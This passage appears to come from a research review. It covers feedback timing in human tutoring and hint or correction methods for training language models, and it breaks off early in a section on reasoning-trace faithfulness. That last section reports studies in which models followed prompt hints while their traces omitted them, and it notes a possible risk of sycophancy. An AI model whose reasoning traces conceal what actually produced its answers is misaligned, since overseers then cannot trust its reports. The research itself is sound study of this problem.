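A third experiment, this one with 32 students, gave a similar result, with 34 errors after immediate feedback and 18 after delayed feedback. The delayed group also corrected 34% of its own errors, compared with 14% for the immediate group. Some of this advantage could come from more practice with the editing software. On the first step of each solution, where editing matters less, the delayed group's lead was too small to be reliable. It spent longer on that step, possibly because its students were planning more.

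One student's session with a Lisp tutor shows that a correction can target the right step without fixing the misunderstanding behind the error. The student wanted the second item in a list. He correctly planned to remove the first item with the function "tail" and then take the "head" of what remained. Lisp evaluates expressions from the inside out, so he needed to type "head" first, but he typed "tail". The tutor told him that it expected "head", which corrected the word but not his mistake about the order of evaluation. He said he wasn't sure why but would go along with it. When the tutor later asked for "tail", he didn't recognise it as part of his own plan. He understood the solution only when he looked back over it at the end.

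Schooler and Anderson suggest that reading the feedback pushed the plan out of the student's working memory. That doesn't apply to self-distillation, where the student model finishes its attempt before any correction arrives. They also suggest that learners whose mistakes are corrected immediately get no practice at finding them. That explanation could apply to self-distillation, because a model that trains only on text without mistakes gets no such practice either.

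### Letting a mistake show its effects

Delaying feedback doesn't, on its own, reliably improve people's long-term memory. Smith and Kimball (2010) report a review of 39 studies of feedback timing and long-term memory. Sixteen favoured delayed feedback, 12 favoured immediate feedback and 11 found no significant difference.

Mathan and Koedinger argued in 2005 that tutor designers should worry less about when to correct and more about the kind of performance they want. The goal might be an expert, who writes the right formula the first time, or what they call an intelligent novice, who may write a wrong one but notices the bad result and fixes it. A tutor meant to produce intelligent novices will let a reasonable mistake stand until its effects appear, then help the learner trace the cause.

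They tested this by teaching temporary office workers to use spreadsheets. In one task, learners multiplied an hourly wage by the hours in several rows. Copying a formula to the next row also moves its cell references down a row, so the copied formula multiplies the hours by the previous row's pay instead of the wage, giving $6,000 where the answer should be $300. Adding a dollar sign to the formula keeps the reference on the wage. One tutor stepped in as soon as a learner entered the formula without the dollar sign. The other waited until the learner had copied the formula, then guided the learner through what had gone wrong.

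Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues report in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that, after nearly three hours of instruction, learners who had seen the effects of their mistakes scored 88% on problems like those they had practised, compared with 79% for the others. A week later, they scored 74% on problems that required them to apply the ideas in new ways, compared with 60% for the others.

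Koedinger and colleagues suspect that delaying the feedback would not have worked without also helping learners reason about the error. They also warn that the method may be less effective where mistakes are harder to notice. The experiment suggests that learners who practise tracing a bad result all the way back to its cause will do better when they later work unaided.

### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

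In most self-distillation for mathematics, the hint is a reference solution that doesn't refer to the student's attempt. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared such solutions with feedback written for each attempt. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the critic was a larger model, QwQ-32B, which received the student's attempt and the reference solution. The critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, staying as close as it could to the student's approach. The hinted teacher then received this edited attempt instead of the reference solution.

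They trained on 282 problems that the student usually failed and tested on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with no hint | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-aligned feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Step-aligned feedback beat the reference solution by only four problems in the second column and one in the third. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint separately for each figure. The lead over GRPO is even weaker evidence for the feedback, because both self-distillation runs used a teacher with thinking mode on and a student with it off. Earlier experiments found large gains in that setting without any hint.

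Their analysis of individual tokens gives a plausible reason for the difference. Suppose a student gives the token "n" a probability of 60% and correctly writes "Let n be the number of coins". If the reference solution calls this number x, the teacher may give "n" only 5%. The token's credit is the change in its log probability, which here is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. Training then discourages a correct step because of its notation. If the hint contains the student's own sentence, the teacher might give "n" 95%, for a credit of about +0.5.

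In Kara and Ersoy's examples, the reference solution produced negative credit almost throughout a fully correct attempt, while the aligned feedback produced positive credit. On an attempt with one wrong step, the aligned feedback produced a sharp cluster of negative credit at the error. The reference solution again produced negative credit nearly everywhere, so the correction of the error was mixed with differences in style.

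The exact copying was essential. When the critic only wrote that a step was correct, without repeating it, the step received negative credit. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the positive credit comes from induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. If so, the teacher favours a correct step because it predicts that text in its prompt will repeat, not because it recognises good reasoning. A mistake that the critic overlooked and copied would then get positive credit too.

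Step-aligned feedback also helps less when the whole approach is wrong. In one example, the student tried value after value until it ran out of tokens. None of the attempt was worth keeping, so the critic wrote a complete solution, and the credit looked much like the credit from a reference solution. In a post with the same title as the paper, Gensyn adds that step-aligned feedback is the most expensive of the three options, because a strong model has to criticise every new attempt, whereas a trainer can reuse a reference solution.

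The experiment compares two kinds of hint that differ in wording as well as location. To isolate the effect of location, a critic could copy the student's attempt in the same way but rewrite a correct step instead of the faulty one.

### Choosing the turns that caused a failure

Agents provide a more direct test, because their attempts consist of separate turns. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) corrects only a few turns in each failed attempt. Suppose an agent picks the wrong Anna from a list of contacts on turn 2, gets no error message, and fails to arrange a meeting with her on turn 7. Looking at each turn alone would identify turn 7 as the mistake. HINT-SD instead has the agent's own model read the whole failed attempt, including the outcome, name up to three turns that contributed to the failure, and write what the agent should have done on each.

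This feedback becomes the teacher's hint, and self-distillation applies only to the tokens of the chosen turn. This avoids penalizing sensible turns that come after a mistake. A teacher given the hint that the agent should have picked the other Anna will assign low probability to most of the later turns, even though they may be sensible responses to the situation the agent was in.

Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on BFCL v3, which requires a series of tool calls in a conversation, and AppWorld, in which an agent completes tasks across several apps. The table gives average success over four attempts.

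| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO, on the whole failed attempt | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenClaw-RL, with feedback on every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, first chosen turn only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, up to three turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

HINT-SD was also 2.26 times as fast per training step as OpenClaw-RL. OpenClaw-RL evaluates each turn using what happens immediately afterward, so the two methods differ in the information they use as well as in which turns they train on. SDPO is a closer comparison because its teacher also receives feedback written after the outcome is known, but it trains on the entire attempt. HINT-SD's lead of 11 points on BFCL and almost 9 on AppWorld is therefore good evidence for training on fewer turns. A version trained on the same number of randomly chosen turns would show how much choosing the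 right turns matters.

Another of their experiments addresses that question more directly. They gave the untrained agent the same feedback message either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty turn in a replay of the failed one. On BFCL, the feedback raised success by 2.7 points when given at the start and 8.7 points when given just before the faulty turn, each compared with the same procedure without feedback. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. The agent could see the feedback in both cases, so the experiment measures how useful the feedback is to a teacher, not what a student later does without it.

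A rule that always corrected the same turn would miss most of these errors. About 37% of the chosen turns were among the first three, 45% were between turns 4 and 8, and the rest were later. The share from turn 9 onward rose from 14.0% to 24.5% during training, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to the agent making fewer early errors.

### Judging a turn by what happened next

HINT-SD depends entirely on a model's written diagnosis. *TurnSight* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results of the agent's own tool calls. After an attempt, it shows the teacher what the tools returned after a given turn and measures how this changes the probability the teacher assigns to what the agent did. It repeats the measurement with results from different distances ahead, and relies on the signal where the measurements agree on whether the turn now looks better or worse.

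In the example with two Annas, a view covering only the next turn might favour the agent's choice, because the contact list returned a valid person. A view covering the next five turns would include the failed meeting and might be unfavourable to that choice. This disagreement is a reason not to trust the early result. Agreement between views is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all come from the same model and could share a mistake.

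*TurnSight* uses the signal to adjust the size of a turn's advantage in reinforcement learning, but never its sign. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25, a harmful turn might get −0.40 and a useful one −0.10. This limits the damage from a wrong judgment. But a useful turn in a failed attempt still gets a penalty, and the agent doesn't learn what it should have done instead of a harmful one. Qu and colleagues report that the method worked on three benchmarks, including tasks outside its training domain.

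Other methods locate and correct errors differently. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a model examines every turn and proposes a corrected action where it finds a fault, and only those turns enter the training loss. *DART-SD* (2026) looks for the point where a failed attempt broke down, finds a successful way to recover from there, and trains only on what follows. Like HINT-SD, it does not train on the sound steps before the breakdown, but it teaches the agent how to continue from that point.

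### A mistake that shows two steps later

An invented example shows why a correction can teach different things at different steps. A theatre sold 30 tickets for a total of $195. Adult tickets cost $8 and child tickets cost $5. The student must find how many adult tickets were sold. The student makes a mistake at step 2, but nothing looks impossible until step 4.

| Step in the attempt | Correction at that step | What it would teach |
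|---|---|---|
| 1. Let a be the number of adult tickets. | A warning about the number of child tickets | Very little, because this step is already right |
| 2. There are a − 30 child tickets. | There are 30 − a child tickets. | To subtract the known part from the total |
| 3. So 8a + 5(a − 30) = 195. | So 8a + 5(30 − a) = 195. | To write an equation that contradicts the line before it |
| 4. So 13a = 345, and a is about 26.5. | So a = 15. | To state an answer that doesn't follow from the work |
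| 4. (The same step) | The number must be whole, so check the earlier steps. | To notice an impossible result and look for its cause |
| 5. The theatre sold 27 adult tickets. | Rounding can't fix an impossible result. | To reject the answer, but not how to find the right one |

With the right expression at step 2, the equation becomes 3a = 45 and the answer is 15. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from the mistaken step 2, but a judge that compared each line with a reference solution would mark both wrong. Replacing either with the reference line could raise the score on this problem while teaching the model to ignore what it has just written.

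Step 2 and the check at step 4 are both good places for a correction. Correcting step 2 makes this mistake less likely. Correcting the check is closer to what Mathan and Koedinger's tutor did, and could help with other mistakes that lead to impossible numbers. Step 5 is a separate mistake, since the student accepted a result it should have questioned. A method that can choose several steps, such as HINT-SD, could correct both the original mistake and the failure to notice it.

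### How well models find the faulty step

Yeo and colleagues checked the turns their model selected by having GPT-5.4-mini independently identify the relevant turns in 631 failed attempts. GPT-5.4-mini classified 90.7% of the 765 selected turns as relevant to the failure, but how often the two models selected exactly the same turn depended on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Share of chosen turns | Same turn | Within one turn |
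|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call that visibly failed | 58.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| A mistake in reasoning or in tracking the state of the task | 32.5% | 57.4% | 85.1% |

Locating the error one turn off may spoil the correction, as the difference between steps 2 and 3 in the ticket example shows. These figures also measure agreement between two models, not accuracy. Both models could pick the same wrong turn, and no human judgments were available to check their choices against. Cursor's missing-tool example is the easier kind of error to locate, because the message "Tool not found" appears right after the bad call that caused it.

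A better judge seems to help. Success rose from 41.9% to 48.6% on BFCL and from 18.5% to 20.8% on AppWorld when GPT-5.4-mini, rather than the agent's own model, wrote the feedback for HINT-SD. The larger model may have located errors more accurately, given better advice about them, or both.

Mathematical reasoning traces are harder to judge than tool calls. The small Qwen3 models in the earlier audit of self-distillation missed most wrong partial attempts, even when given the solution. It also isn't clear where one step ends and the next begins. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to evaluate reasoning traces, notes that a model asked to mark the steps may divide the same trace differently each time or change its wording. Most researchers start a new step at each blank line, so a single step can contain both a mistake and its correction. SPLICE partly avoids the problem by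 cutting after the last constructive paragraph, which doesn't require finding the first error.

### Mistakes that the attempt has already repaired

The first wrong step may not be the right one to correct, even if a judge can always find it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a trace serve as premises for later ones, and finds that wrong steps seldom affect the final answer in the reasoning models it studied. Of the wrong steps that the answer didn't depend on, the models dropped 40.0% by trying another strategy, corrected 33.3% after checking their work, and discarded another 10% after rejecting an assumption behind them. The results varied by model and subject. On AIME problems, a larger share of errors affected the answer in OpenAI's open model GPT-oss and in models that don't write long reasoning traces.

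If a trace repairs its first mistake but later fails for another reason, correcting the first mistake won't fix the answer. The correction could also do harm if it leaves out the repair, because the model then has one fewer example of checking its work.

Mistakes at the start may be an exception. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that errors in the first step can substantially lower a model's final performance. Generating several first steps and continuing only from the best reduced the computation needed to answer by up to 70%. The first step often sets the approach for the rest, so a bad one may be harder to recover from than a slip in the middle of a calculation.

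A trainer can test whether a suspected step did damage by having the model continue several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If the model succeeds much less often from just after it, the step is worth correcting. This takes far less compute than testing every step in a long trace, but it only works on problems the model can sometimes solve. On the very hard problems that Yang and colleagues used to test InT, almost every attempt failed from either point, so the comparison could not have shown whether the mistake mattered.

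## Withdrawing help as the learner improves

Even a hint about the right step can do harm if it stays after the learner no longer needs it. Students new to a subject usually learn more from seeing full solutions, but more advanced students can learn more without them. In several experiments, language models also did slightly better on unaided tests when their hints shrank or disappeared during training. It isn't clear that removing the hints gradually caused the improvement.

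### Worked examples

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared students who studied solved algebra problems with students who mostly solved such problems themselves. Studying the solutions took much less time, and the students who did so later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. In these experiments, it appeared only on problems with the same structure as those in the lesson.

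*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri et al., 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average advantage of 0.48 standard deviations for worked examples.

Studying a worked solution is usually thought to help beginners because it spares their limited working memory. A student who already knows the method doesn't need that help and may only be distracted by reading each step. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this pattern the expertise reversal effect in 2003. In their experiments, trade apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but more from solving problems as they gained experience.

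A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*, found across 60 studies that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with more knowledge did better with less help, by about 0.4. This is good evidence that the right amount of help depends on the learner, but it doesn't show how quickly a teacher should withdraw it.

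### Removing solved steps one at a time

Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues proposed gradually replacing worked examples with problems, which they called fading. In the invented example below, a bag holds five red and three blue marbles, and the student has to find the probability of drawing two red ones in a row without putting the first one back.

| Stage | Steps the student sees | What the student does |
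|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first is red with probability 5/8. The second is then red with probability 4/7. Multiplying gives 5/14. | Studies the solution |
| 2 | The first is red with probability 5/8. The second is then red with probability 4/7. | Multiplies the probabilities |
| 3 | The first is red with probability 5/8. | Finds the second probability and multiplies |
| 4 | None | Solves the whole problem |

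A real lesson would use a new problem of the same kind at each stage, so that the student couldn't just remember the answer.

In 2002, Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues published a school experiment and two laboratory experiments that compared fading with the usual practice of alternating full examples and problems. Fading led to better scores, at least on problems similar to those in the lesson. Removing the last step first, as in the table, worked better than removing the first step first.

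A fixed sequence of stages can move too fast for one student and too slowly for another. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) compared three versions of the Cognitive Tutor in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*. One had only problems, one gradually withdrew worked examples on a fixed schedule, and one withdrew them according to how well each student understood them. In both a laboratory and a classroom experiment, students learned most with the adaptive version and least with problems alone. In the marble example, if a student still thought the second probability was 5/8, an adaptive tutor could keep showing the correct value but stop showing the multiplication.

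### Why a model can outgrow a hint

GRPO needs groups of attempts that mix successes and failures, and this, rather than working memory, explains why a language model would outgrow a hint. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time alone and 50% with a hint. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 34% without the hint and 99% with it. If the model later solves the problem 50% of the time alone and 97% with the hint, the chance becomes 99% without the hint and 22% with it.

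*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the SAGE method, proves a general version of this result. Training changes the success rate, so a hint that brings it close to the ideal 50% at the start will usually not remain the best hint.

Withdrawing the hint also lets the model practise solving problems without it, as it will have to in the final test. A model that always gets the hint may learn to depend on it.

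### SAGE's hint levels

SAGE first has the model attempt each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the model tries again with a level 1 hint, then level 2, then level 3, stopping as soon as an attempt succeeds. The model writes these hints itself from a reference solution. When the same problem comes up again, SAGE starts over without a hint, so the model stops getting hints on a problem once it solves it alone at least once in a group of attempts.

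One of SAGE's example problems is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 equals b + 7 and 97 equals 9b + 7.

| Level | Hint |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write both numbers as expressions in b, then restate the condition in terms of a simple linear expression. |
| 2 | If b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which b cancels. |
| 3 | Calculate 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7), which is a constant. List the constant's divisors and keep those that make b greater than 9. |

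The constant is −56, so b + 7 must be 28 or 56. The bases are 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. Even at level 3, the model has to do the arithmetic and find the divisors.

As training went on, Llama-3.2-3B needed hints on fewer problems. SAGE gives a hint only after unaided attempts have failed, so the decline shows that the model was getting better at its training problems without help, but not whether it could solve new ones.

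### Does the strength of the hint matter?

The SAGE experiments tested hint strength by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems it had never solved in an earlier training run. Each version received hints at one level throughout. The table gives average unaided scores on six mathematics benchmarks after up to 200 training steps. The model scored 53.3% before training and 54.1% after training without hints.

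| Source of the hints | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it changes | 56.7% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| The original model | 55.6% | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |

Every kind of hint led to a better score than no hint, but stronger hints were not consistently better. With hints from the changing model, scores for the three levels differed by only 0.7 points.

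With longer training, constant level 2 hints reached 58.3%, while the full SAGE method, which chooses the hint level for each problem, reached 59.2%. This 0.9-point difference is weak evidence for withdrawing hints. SAGE can also give stronger hints than level 2, so its advantage could have come from extra help on the hardest problems.

SAGE-LIGHT, a faster-training version of SAGE, raises a problem's hint level whenever the model's success rate on its last pass through the problems was below 35%, and never lowers the level. Its average mathematics scores were 0.4 to 1.1 points below SAGE's on three models. But on Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as ordinary GRPO, while SAGE-LIGHT took 1.2 times as long, so SAGE's extra attempts may explain its higher scores.

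### Withdrawing hints on a schedule

Li and colleagues used a simpler schedule for QuestA. Their model saw the first half of each solution for 100 training steps, then the first quarter for 1,900. Like Renkl and Atkinson's more successful version of fading, this removes the later steps first. It worked better than showing half of each solution throughout, which led to an average unaided score of 60.3%, no better than the 60.4% from training without hints.

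Half a solution was too much help for most of these problems. Before training, the model solved 68% of them in all eight attempts when it saw half the solution. That fell to 27% when it saw a quarter and 25% when it saw nothing, so a quarter of the solution barely helped. When Li and colleagues added a final stage with no hints, the model didn't improve further.

Shortening the hint from half of the solution to a quarter also gave the model more problems to learn from. Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. By their counts for the untrained model, about 1,850 problems qualified with half of the solution and about 10,650 with a quarter. They didn't test giving a quarter throughout training, which would have shown whether starting with half made any difference.

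Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smoother schedule. The share of a reference reasoning trace that the model sees at training step t is

share = initial share · exp(−γ · t · initial success rate),

where γ sets the speed. Suppose the initial share is 50%. By the time γ · t reaches 5, a problem that the model first solved half the time has a share of about 4%, and one that it first solved 10% of the time still has about 30%. The formula uses only the *initial* success rate, so it doesn't respond to what the model learns later. If the model never solved a problem at first, the exponent is always zero and the hint never shrinks.

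*ADHint* (2025) adjusts the size of the hint to the difficulty of the problem. It scored best when it showed the model at most 20% of the reference reasoning, and worse with a higher or lower limit. With the 20% limit, the average reward for attempts with hints stayed between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the level at which mixed groups are most common.

### Keeping the most important step longest

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes hints by importance instead of position. Its method, PieceHint, has GPT-4 divide each solution into pieces and rate them from 1 to 5, mainly by how much the later steps depend on them. The model gets three pieces if it initially solves a problem at most 15% of the time, one if it succeeds more often but at most 35% of the time, and none otherwise. Every second time the problem comes up, PieceHint removes the least important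 remaining piece. After six appearances at most, the model has to solve the problem without hints.

In one of their examples, a farmer has chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the chickens hide their heads and each goose stands on one foot, but the number of visible feet minus the number of visible heads is the same as during the day. The farmer counts 56 feet during the day and wants to know how many heads are visible at night. The key step is to see that there are as many geese as chickens, because hiding a chicken's head raises the difference by one and lifting a goose's foot lowers it by one. The rest is routine algebra, and the answer is 14. A hint that shows the first three steps of the written solution stops just before the key step. PieceHint would give that step and remove it last.

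Fang and colleagues compared gradual withdrawal with keeping the same pieces throughout training. On Nemotron-1.5B, the model also used for QuestA, withdrawal led to a higher unaided score on all six benchmarks. The table lists this result with the others. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the benchmarks differ between rows.

| Method | Before training | Hints reduced or adjusted | Hints kept constant | Trained without hints |
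|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestA | 53.1% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| PieceHint | 55.5% | 62.6% | 60.8% | Not reported |
| SAGE | 53.3% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 54.1% |

Fan and colleagues' multilingual experiments also favoured withdrawal. PieceHint is the best controlled of these comparisons, because both versions began with the same hints and only one had them withdrawn. Even so, the model with constant hints gained 5.3 points when tested without them, about three quarters of the 7.1 points gained with withdrawal. It did not depend on its hints the way run A did in the invented example.

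Fang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reliance on the hints. Constant hints may instead have made more of the problems too easy to learn from. Testing both final models *with* hints would help separate these explanations. If the model trained with constant hints did better than the other model with hints but worse without them, that would suggest dependence. If it did worse in both tests, it had probably just learned less.

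None of the three comparisons shows that the withdrawal has to be gradual. A developer could remove every hint at once halfway through training, or mix problems with and without hints from the start, as POPE does. Comparing these alternatives with PieceHint's schedule would show whether gradual withdrawal itself helps or whether any practice without hints is enough.

### Learning to write the correction

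Developers can also withdraw outside help by training a model to produce its own. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to do this. In both, the model answers a problem, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again. The aim is to improve the model's first answer, because users often have no critique to give.

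One method, RLTF-SD, trains the model to give its revised answer in response to the original problem alone. To calculate a revision's advantage, it subtracts the average reward of the first answers from the revision's reward. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Comparing revisions only with one another would work less well, because if the critique made all of them correct, all the advantages would be zero.

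The other method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the judge's critique, token by token, from the problem and the model's own answer. This training is added to ordinary reinforcement learning and lets the model learn from failed answers, since a critique of a wrong answer contains many tokens to predict.

Song and colleagues' project page reports the accuracy of first answers, which the models give without any critique. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The mathematics results in the table are for models trained on a problem set called DAPO.

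| Test | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO with critiques and revisions | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

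Practising with critiques was not enough by itself. GRPO with critiques and revisions was no better than GRPO with a single answer, except on the binary matrix puzzle. Both new methods did better than either version of GRPO. The gains were very large on puzzles but only a few points in mathematics. Each puzzle has a single set of rules, which a model may be able to learn from critiques of other examples, while mathematics problems require many different methods.

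The content of the critique also mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, RLTF-SD did much worse. This differs from the self-distillation experiments in which a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as a solution to the right one.

RLTF-SD removes the feedback from the prompt when it updates the model. Its success is somewhat surprising, because a version of SAGE that did the same with its hints scored 56.5%, compared with 59.2% for the normal version. RLTF-SD and SAGE calculate advantages differently and use different kinds of help, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

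A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers at test time. Models trained with RLTF-FM improved when they did this, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. The model receives no outside hints in such a test, but it uses more computation and has several chances to answer.

### Learning from a teacher's feedback

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) instead wanted models to make better use of corrections during a conversation. Their teacher can be a copy of the student that also sees the reference solution or the results of hidden software tests. It comments on each wrong answer without giving the right one, and the student earns a reward if it succeeds within a set number of turns.

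On mathematics problems, this training made Gemma 3 12B better at using a teacher's feedback, but its first answers improved no more than they did with ordinary reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. A developer who only wanted better unaided answers could have used either of those simpler methods.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and tested it without a teacher on ten other tasks, including games, mazes and code editing. It averaged 53.5, compared with 48.8 for the original model and 48.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from three tasks (a word-grouping puzzle, mazes and circuit decoding), and the model got slightly worse at code editing. The tasks also run over several turns, so the model may still have received useful information from a game's response to each move.

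Klissarov and colleagues then trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. Afterward, the model could act as its own teacher and correct itself. It did better this way than with the teacher that had the solution, which they call surprising. The result suggests that predicting corrections can replace outside help, at least when the model has several tries.

In Klissarov and colleagues' examples, the original Gemini model kept repeating a wrong answer after the teacher had explained the mistake, while the trained model reconsidered. But the teacher had access to the right answer during training, and users often don't. Klissarov and colleagues warn that the same training might encourage sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user who is wrong.

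### Who decides when to stop helping

Salden and colleagues' results favour adapting the help to the learner, which requires judging when the learner is ready for less of it. Language models judge this badly by default, at least when they tutor children. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested seven models with TutorMoments, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in August 2026.

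The benchmark uses transcripts of real mathematics tutoring for students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the work easier or asked for harder thinking. A language model took over from the tutor at 520 of these moments and wrote three replies to a simulated student. It was tested with two prompts: one prompt only had the model use what it knew about great tutoring, while the other included guidance on when to help and when to ask for harder thinking.

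| Tutor | Asked for harder thinking when appropriate: basic prompt | Same: detailed prompt | Avoided too much help: basic prompt | Same: detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.8% | 83.1% | 46.2% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5% | 79.2% | 43.7% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.8% | 49.2% | 37.9% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.3% | 71.2% | 54.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.8% | 64.6% | 59.8% | 81.7% |
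| GPT 5.5 | 4.6% | 53.1% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 2.3% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 59.8% |

With the basic prompt, most of the models gave too much help more than half the time. The human tutors in the transcripts scored 18.2% on asking for harder thinking and 49.6% on avoiding too much help. These scores aren't evidence that the tutors were worse than a well-prompted model, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have been better.

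The detailed prompt improved every score, but it also described the behaviour that the benchmark rewards. Zhang, Ross and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how differently each tutor acted in the two kinds of situation. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was about 0.18 with either prompt. With the detailed prompt, the model seems to have asked for harder thinking more often in general, without getting much better at recognising when a student was ready for it. According to Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), models with the detailed prompt mostly asked students to explain their answers, while human tutors were much more likely to let students work alone.

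Claude Opus 4.8 also scored the replies, including its own, and missed nearly half of the cases where teachers had seen a tutor ask for harder thinking. The scores measure how the tutors behaved, not whether students learned.

A model that writes hints for another model in training could also tend to help too much. SPLICE limits this by lowering the hint level whenever the solution improves, though its tutor still gave too much help on some problems. SAGE withholds the hint whenever an unaided attempt succeeds, so the decision doesn't depend on a tutor's judgment.

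But a model can also succeed on a problem it has seen before by remembering the answer, as run B did in the invented example. SAGE would then stop giving hints even though the model hadn't learned the method. Before withdrawing a hint, a trainer could have the model attempt a new problem that needs the same step. This would take more work, but it would base the decision on what the model can do with unfamiliar problems.

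## Whether a corrected model's reasoning trace shows how it reached its answer

A model trained with hints may solve new problems without hints and still write a reasoning trace that misdescribes how it solved them. In tests, language models have often followed a hint without mentioning it. After one kind of self-distillation, a model cited a reference solution it couldn't see. Training with hints doesn't necessarily make traces misleading, but a trace that reads well is poor evidence that the model needed the steps in it.

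### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what in fact produced the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint's influence.

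If 40 answers switch to the hinted answer and 10 of those traces acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness score is 25%. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so that a switch is less likely to be an ordinary mistake. It also avoids multiple-choice questions, on which a model could pick the hinted answer by guessing.

Other definitions of faithfulness lead to other tests. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

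The hint test has limited relevance to targeted correction, because its hints are in the prompt when the model answers. After targeted correction, the hint is no longer in the prompt, but its influence remains in the model's weights. A model that discloses every hint in its prompt could still be unable to report how training changed it.

### The early results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models toward wrong answers, for example by suggesting an answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, and the models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

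In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to write long reasoning traces, checking whether the traces mentioned hints that changed the models' answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

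Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that a hint suggested. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that with ordinary rewards for correct answers, faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off. HiLL and similar methods also reward attempts made with a hint in the prompt, without rewarding the model for mentioning it. Their hints are meant to be sound, though, and a model may be less likely to mention a sound hint.

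Young also reviews a result in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, tests with wrong hints will overstate how often models acknowledge the helpful hints used in training.

### Newer measurements

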